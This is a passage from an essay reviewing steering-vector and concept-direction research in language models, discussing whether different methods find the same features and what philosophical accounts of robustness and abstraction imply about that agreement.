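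The perpendicular vectors changed the classifiers' scores for the traits much less. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that the changes in the logits are scattered over the vocabulary and do not consistently strengthen or weaken the trait. This is plausible, since a random vector has only a small component along the gradient of any one score. But the two edits would then have the same effect on one behaviour, which is a much weaker similarity than producing the same outputs.

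Even this weaker claim has limited support. One weakness, mentioned earlier, is that the classifier tests added only vectors of length one, unlike the logit tests. When the researchers tried 50 perpendicular directions for each trait, the average standardised difference exceeded their own limit of 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In a test on different kinds of prompt, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The researchers attribute this to noisy classifiers, but the measure divides by the standard deviation, so noisier scores would normally make a given difference look smaller.

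In the comparison of mean differences with first principal components discussed earlier, three of the ten cosines were negative, which could simply mean that nobody fixed the signs of the components. The two vectors in each of these pairs may have pushed a trait in opposite directions, and similar scores would then suggest that neither vector had much effect.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed steering vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, but all seven types had the intended effect on average, and none was clearly best. The effects varied widely between examples, though, and were often the opposite of what was intended. Two vectors could therefore have the same average effect while succeeding on different examples, so a test of transfer should compare them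 example by example.

### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors that produce code

A 2024 experiment found roughly 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that each made a small chat model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, write code. The researcher started with a vector of length 7 that made the model answer in Python when added at layer 8, then trained new vectors one at a time to produce the same activations at layer 16, keeping each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On one prompt, about the first 700 gave next-token probabilities close to those under the original vector.

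The researcher trained these vectors to have similar effects from layer 16 onwards. The experiment shows that layers 9 to 16 can turn hundreds of perpendicular inputs into similar outputs.

A linear response would allow this only if the vectors were long enough. Suppose that n perpendicular vectors of length one all have cosine c with the gradient g. The squares of the cosines can add up to at most 1, so

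n ≤ 1/c²

For 800 vectors, c can be at most 0.035, so each vector must be long to have much effect. The new vectors had lengths of around 20. At these lengths, a linear response could explain 800 equal effects if the original vector's cosine with g was no more than about 0.10.

But the response was not linear. Adding the average of the first 20 vectors produced no code, although averaging vectors with the same g·v leaves g·v unchanged and so would not change a linear response. Averaging n perpendicular vectors of equal length divides the length by √n, and when the researcher multiplied the averages by √n, the model wrote code again. Some of the individual vectors also stopped producing code when shortened to length 7.

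These results would fit an effect that grows with the square of the edit's size. Averaging 20 vectors would then cut the effect to a twentieth, if the vectors do not interact, and multiplying the average by √20 would restore it. Shortening a vector from length 20 to length 7 would leave 12% of its effect. If this explanation is right, subtracting the vectors should produce code just as adding them does, which would be easy to test.

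The vectors may also work through pathways that the model does not normally use. One could check this by measuring whether the model's activations have unusually large components along these vectors when it writes code without steering.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a steering vector that helps a model solve maths problems. They then trained two more at the same layer, each perpendicular to the earlier ones. Accuracy fell with each successive vector, at both layer 14 and layer 15.

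The different starting points may explain the different results. If training finds the vector that points along g, every perpendicular vector has a first-order effect of zero. The original code vector came from a search for large changes of any kind, so better directions for producing code probably remained. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

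### Vectors trained at different layers

Sinii and colleagues also trained one vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Without steering, the model averaged 14.3% on six maths benchmarks. A single vector raised the average to between 35% and 40% at 25 of the 28 layers.

Early vectors do not simply turn into the later layers' vectors as they pass through the network, so this does not explain why the different vectors produce the same behaviour. The researchers measured how each vector changed the activations at later layers. The shift caused by the vector at layer 14 had an average cosine of 0.53 with the vector trained for layer 15, but the cosine fell to 0.11 at layer 20 and 0.05 at layer 25.

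By the end of the network, however, most of the vectors had similar effects on the activations. The average shifts caused by vectors at any two layers before the last had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, while the shift caused by the last layer's vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.21 with the others. Sinii and colleagues conclude that different layers use different mechanisms. Their evidence is strong for the last layer but weaker for the others, whose effects partly converge.

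The last layer's vector mostly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Just appending "To" to the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. The vector one layer earlier worked mainly through the final MLP and the output matrix. It also made "To" more likely, along with words such as "calculations" and symbols that introduce comments in code.

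These two vectors raised accuracy to 29.4% and 36.9%, so their effects also differed in size. Their mechanisms suggest that if the prompt already ended in "To", the last layer's vector should lose much of its benefit, while the earlier vector should lose less. Comparing accuracy on ordinary prompts would not reveal this difference.

### What a cosine predicts

How much a cosine says about two vectors' effects depends on how closely either of them points along the gradient. Let u and v have length one, let c be their cosine, and let a be the cosine between v and g. If the response is linear, the effect of v is proportional to a, and the effect of u lies between

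ac − √((1 − a²)(1 − c²)) and ac + √((1 − a²)(1 − c²))

on the same scale. The table gives the range when u and v have a cosine of 0.9. It also gives the lowest cosine at which u can have exactly the same effect as v, which is 2a² − 1.

| Cosine of v with the gradient | Effect of u as a multiple of v's, at a cosine of 0.9 | Lowest cosine that allows equal effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.4 to 5.2 | −0.98 |
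| 0.3 | −0.5 to 2.3 | −0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 to 1.5 | −0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.62 |

When a and c are both positive, the two vectors are guaranteed to push the behaviour the same way only if a² + c² is greater than 1. If v is far from the gradient, a high cosine between the two vectors does not guarantee a similar effect, and a low or negative cosine does not rule one out. If v is close to the gradient, the cosine indicates whether the effects are similar.

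These are extreme cases, and a cosine predicts much better when the difference between two vectors is random. For an activation with 4,096 entries, a = 0.3 and c = 0.9, the effect of u can be anywhere from −50% to 230% of v's effect. If the part of u perpendicular to v points in a random direction, the effect will typically be 88% to 92% of v's. A cosine should therefore work well for comparing two mean differences computed from different samples of the same data.

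Vectors from different methods differ systematically because each method is biased towards certain directions. This may be why the DAS directions in the sentiment study had larger effects than the vectors they resembled.

The prediction holds even less well for large edits. If the response were linear, random directions would have an average effect near zero, but Luo and colleagues measured sizeable effects.

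Identical vectors can have different effects if the layers after them differ. Sinii and colleagues moved sets of vectors, one for each layer, between related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. But vectors trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 35.8% to 34.8%.

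## What agreement between methods would show about whether features are real

When intervening along a probe direction, a mean difference and an SAE latent changes a behaviour in the same way, researchers may conclude that the network really has a variable for the concept. Philosophers and psychologists studied this kind of inference and worked out when it fails long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

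### Three arguments from agreement

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls something robust if several independent ways of detecting or deriving it give the same result. Sight and touch, for example, locate a table's edges in the same place, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way. If m methods each have probability p of being wrong and their errors are independent, the probability that all are wrong is pᵐ, or 0.8% for three methods that are each wrong 20% of the time.

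The methods for finding concept directions have different weaknesses. A probe can read information that the network ignores, a mean difference can include irrelevant differences between texts, and DAS can find a dormant pathway. If these faults were independent, they would be unlikely to produce vectors with the same effects.

Wimsatt also thinks disagreement can be informative. If two instruments measure the same thing but give different readings, the difference must come from how each instrument interacts with it, and explaining the difference improves both measurements. For probes and mean differences, the formula w = S⁻¹m explains how the two vectors should differ, so a low cosine between them is not in itself evidence against a shared variable.

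Hacking (1983), in *Experimentation and scientific realism*, puts more weight on using things than on detecting them. Physicists first measured the electron's charge and mass, but Hacking argues that electrons stopped being hypothetical once physicists could systematically use them to produce effects in other parts of nature. Steering looks similar, because a researcher can reliably use a sentiment vector to change reviews.

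But successful steering may not show that the network has the variable the researcher had in mind. For example, adding to the second hidden value of the three-unit network reliably raises the output, but that value carries no information about x. *Five theses on instrumental realism* concludes more cautiously that reliable intervention guarantees contact with some piece of the real world, whatever it may be. By this standard, steering shows that a direction has real effects, but not which concept, if any, the network uses it for.

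Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, dealt with a similar problem in psychological testing. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of different traits. Both matter because a score depends on the method as well as the trait. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test for courtesy. The ratings may mostly have reflected how much the children liked each other.

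Campbell and Fiske therefore measure several traits with several methods and compare all the correlations. To do the same for concept directions, a researcher could find vectors for truthfulness and sentiment with both a probe and DAS, edit the same prompts with all four, and correlate the changes in output. Campbell and Fiske's four requirements would then be:

1. Different methods' vectors for one concept have clearly similar effects.
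2. Those effects are more similar than the effects of vectors that differ in both concept and method.
3. They are also more similar than the effects of one method's vectors for different concepts.
4. The pattern of similarities between concepts is the same for every method. If probe edits for truthfulness resemble probe edits for confidence, the same should hold for DAS edits.

Most comparisons of concept directions test only the first requirement. The second matters because strong edits can disrupt a model in similar ways whatever their direction. In the sycophancy experiment described earlier, random directions had about a quarter of the real vector's effect.

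### Whether the methods are independent

Wimsatt warns that robustness can be an illusion if the methods share a source of error. His main example is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on groups as well as on individuals. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models, almost all of which predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Then an experiment with flour beetles found that it could overwhelm individual selection. Each model made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, all of which worked against group selection.

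*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) discusses the mesosome, a structure that biologists saw in bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s with both light and electron microscopes. Most scientists now think that sample preparation created it. A set of labelled texts can cause the same kind of shared error in the search for concept directions. If the positive texts are also more formal, a probe, a mean difference and DAS can all find a direction for formality and appear to confirm each other.

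Stegenga and Menon state the independence condition in terms of probabilities. Let H be the hypothesis that the feature is real, and let E₁ and E₂ be two results that support it. If the results are independent of each other both when H is true and when it is false, then

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) / P(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = [P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not H)] × [P(E₂ | H) / P(E₂ | not H)]

For example, suppose a method gives a positive result 90% of the time when a feature exists and 30% of the time when it does not. One positive result then raises the probability that the feature exists from 50% to 75%, and a second from an independent method with the same rates raises it to 90%. But if the second method always gives the same result as the first because both respond to formality, the probability stays at 75%.

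Using very different instruments does not guarantee this kind of independence. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder in which half of the suspects come from La Jolla. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, but only 20% have both. Of the other suspects, 40% have blond hair, and the same 40% have type A blood. Finding either a blond hair or a type A bloodstain at the scene would make it more likely that the murderer came from La Jolla, but finding both would make it less likely.

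They doubt that experimenters can usually know the probabilities involved. Interpretability researchers have an advantage because they can train small networks with and without a given variable and count how often two methods agree in each case.

The methods share different things, depending on which two a researcher compares:

| Vectors compared | What they share | How they could agree without a common variable |
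|---|---|---|
| Probe and mean difference | The same labelled activations | Both pick up a difference in style between the two sets of texts |
| Mean difference and DAS | Often the same texts | The style difference also affects the output that DAS learns from |
| Probe and SAE latent picked for detection | The labels that train the probe and select the latent | The latent that best separates the texts detects their style |
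| Mean difference and SAE latent picked without those labels | The assumption that the concept is a direction | Both approximate something more complicated than a direction |

Methods can agree for purely mathematical reasons. A probe and a mean difference computed from the same texts point in nearly the same direction whenever there is little nuisance variation for the probe to cancel, so a cosine of 0.99 between them adds almost no independent evidence that the concept is real.

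An SAE should provide better evidence, because its training does not use the concept labels. Picking the best latent from a large dictionary can produce a match by chance, but only a weak one. Among 16,384 random decoder directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2-2B's activations, the one closest to a given vector would typically have a cosine of only about 0.08 with it. A much higher cosine is unlikely to be luck, but it could still come from a confound in the texts used to pick the latent.

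Campbell and Fiske's comparisons will not reveal such a confound if all the methods use the same texts for a given concept. Suppose that each vector has length one and consists of three perpendicular parts, with squared lengths of 0.2 for the concept, 0.5 for a confound in its texts and 0.3 for the method. Two methods' vectors for one concept then have a cosine of 0.7, while one method's vectors for two concepts have a cosine of 0.3 if their texts have different confounds. If the two methods' vectors for one concept also had similar effects, those effects would seem to come from the concept. But if the two methods used texts with different confounds, the cosine for the same concept would fall to 0.2. Researchers should therefore treat the texts as part of the method and vary them too.

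Even if the methods use separate texts, they might all assume that a concept is a direction. Stegenga and Menon consider a shared assumption harmless when it is extremely well supported. The linear representation hypothesis is not that well supported, given counterexamples such as the circular representation of days of the week.

The direction for name order in GPT-2's residual stream is among the best supported by different kinds of evidence, because DAS, the gradient of attention scores and the activity of attention heads on ordinary sentences all pointed to it. All three tests used the same kind of sentence, but a confound in those sentences would not easily explain why the expected heads write to and read from this direction.

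Even then, Stegenga and Menon would say, the agreement makes the hypothesis more probable without settling that the feature is real.

### Several perfect explanations of one network

Independent methods might also disagree because there is no single right answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. Many algorithms compute XOR. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", then checks that only the first is true. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks whether either is true.

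The researchers tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to map their variables onto the network with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm. They also looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found 85, and could interpret the units of each part as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. Larger networks had more perfect mappings, with a median of 8 for networks with two units per hidden layer and 3,700 for networks with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

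XOR is an unusually weak test because it has only four combinations of inputs, apart from the small amounts of noise the researchers added. The number of explanations fell as they trained networks to compute more logic gates at once, from one to four. They also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network could hold a variable in two places. But the problem also arises in a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, whose last few layers contained 3,209 parts that each reproduced those layers' behaviour.

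If many mappings score 100% on a test, two methods can each find one of them without finding the same variable. Their edits would still produce the same outputs on that test, so matching outputs do not show that the methods give the same account of how the network works.

But having many perfect mappings makes some kinds of agreement more informative. If two methods each picked one of 159 mappings at random, they would pick the same one about 0.6% of the time, so repeated agreement would need an explanation. One mapping might match the network better in some way that IIA does not measure, or the methods might share a bias, for example towards directions with high variance.

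Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, propose requiring each mechanism in the algorithm to have its own counterpart in the network, as well as requiring the two to respond alike to interventions. They also note that researchers have not agreed on which notion of abstraction suits which situation.

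### Whether an explanation has to generalise

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on how freely we may redescribe the network's activations. Their example is the task of comparing two pairs of objects, where the obvious algorithm checks each pair first.

Suppose a circuit computes the answer from all four objects in one step. It also computes whether the first pair matches but doesn't use this value, so changing it has no effect on the answer. But an experimenter could reproduce the effect of changing "the first pair matches" in the obvious algorithm by also rewriting the step that computes the answer. If such rewriting counts as an intervention, the circuit implements the obvious algorithm.

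Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this result and the theorem that unrestricted alignment maps can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network. They consider these real cases of implementation, but think implementation alone may not explain much. A good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs. For example, a child who compares each pair of shapes should be able to do the same with arrows, once the child can tell up from down. Nothing about the one-step circuit would lead us to expect this. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite experiments in which variables located with linear methods helped predict how language models would do on variations of a task, such as the same price question in a different currency.

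Sutter and colleagues, who proved the theorem, conclude instead that causal abstraction is empty without an assumption about how networks encode information. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity in an alignment map to accept in exchange for a higher IIA. The disagreement is partly about the word "implement", since both sides think a useful explanation needs some restriction on the maps.

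Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. That was true for one of the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tested, but in other experiments such networks reached an IIA of 100%. The flexible maps' failure on new names supports the reply better, because maps that explain little would be expected to fail a test of generalisation.

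This requirement can't distinguish between the 159 mappings for XOR, because the task has no new kinds of input to test. We can always test a language model on more inputs, so the requirement could rule out many more explanations there, though perhaps more than one would remain.

### Four readings of a feature

Realists hold that the network has one variable for the concept and that well-made interventions converge on it. Wimsatt's argument supports this view when the methods are independent. Realists expect methods to agree more closely as researchers balance their texts, match the strength of the interventions and choose the right token position.

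On a perspectival reading, each method shows a real aspect of the network, and the methods' effects agree only within a limited range. For example, a probe shows what can be read from an activation, while a mean difference comes closer to showing how the network writes the concept. Geiger, Harding and Icard come close to this position when they suggest that the right mappings may vary with the system and the task. If this reading is correct, better data should make the boundaries between methods clearer but not remove them.

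Pragmatists count any direction that serves a purpose as a feature. Méloux and colleagues describe pragmatism as one possible response to their results, in which researchers judge an explanation by how well it predicts or controls behaviour and stop asking whether it is the only true one. On this view, there is no general reason to expect a direction that works for one purpose to work for another. For example, a vector that detects unsafe requests need not make a model refuse them. Méloux and colleagues think that stating such goals resolves the dispute over interpretability illusions. Stating the goal settles whether a DAS direction is useful for control, but not whether the MLP carries the signal when nobody intervenes on it.

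On a structural reading, methods share a pattern of relations and effects, and the vector itself matters less. Wimsatt gives an example from ecology, where changeable weather, patchy habitats and low productivity affect species in similar ways because they all make the environment less certain. Similarly, different vectors might matter only through their common effect on later layers, like the refusal vectors that acted through shared circuits. This reading also predicts that concepts will be related in the same way whichever method a researcher uses, which is Campbell and Fiske's fourth requirement.

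| Reading | Prediction about transfer | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | Effects converge as researchers correct known errors | A gap that remains after the corrections |
| Perspectival | Effects agree within stable limits that depend on what each method measures | Agreement everywhere, or limits that change unpredictably |
| Pragmatic | Effects agree where purposes overlap, with no expectation elsewhere | Regular agreement on tests unrelated to those purposes |
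| Structural | Different vectors have the same effects on later layers | Equal behaviour through unrelated later components |

### Results that would separate the readings

Some common findings fit all four readings. Suppose that steering with a probe direction and steering with a mean-difference vector from the same texts both make reviews more positive. A realist would say that the two methods found one variable. A perspectival realist would say that the test lies within the range the methods share. A pragmatist would say that both directions serve the same purpose, and a structuralist would say that they have the same effects. Failing to find the latent labelled with a concept in that concept's steering vector does not decide between the readings either, because the label may be wrong.

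A more informative test would use inputs that the model gets wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for calling something a representation: it carries information, the system uses that information, and it can be wrong. Suppose a model classifies a sarcastic review as positive. If it has one sentiment variable, the reading along each method's vector should be "positive", and changing that reading to "negative" should correct the model's answer. A probe trained on the true labels might instead give "negative", based on cues that the model doesn't use. That would be evidence that the probe had not found the same variable as the other methods, unless the model's error arose only in later layers.

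Researchers could also take one method's vector, subtract its component along another method's vector, and steer with the remainder. If both methods had found the same single direction, the remainder should have little effect. If it still changed the behaviour, researchers could freeze the later parts of the model that carry the other vector's effect and steer with the remainder again. The structural reading would gain support if the remainder then stopped changing the behaviour. If the effect survived, the two vectors would be changing the behaviour in different ways, which fits the perspectival and pragmatic readings better.

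Testing whether better data closes the gap between methods should help to distinguish the realist and perspectival readings. In the comparison of probes and mean differences in three language models, the best vectors for steering stayed closer to the mean difference than the best vectors for reading did, even with matched texts. This looks like the stable difference that the perspectival reading predicts. A realist could reply that S⁻¹m and m are two views of one variable, since a formula connects them. But realists could use that reply to explain away any disagreement, so they need to say in advance which differences they would accept as effects of the method.

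The pragmatic reading is the hardest to test because it rules out so little. Researchers could choose vectors for one purpose, such as changing the tone of reviews, and compare them on another, such as predicting which reviews the model will recommend to a friend. If vectors from independent methods kept agreeing on tasks that nobody had chosen them for, the agreement would be compatible with the pragmatic reading, but only the other readings would explain it.
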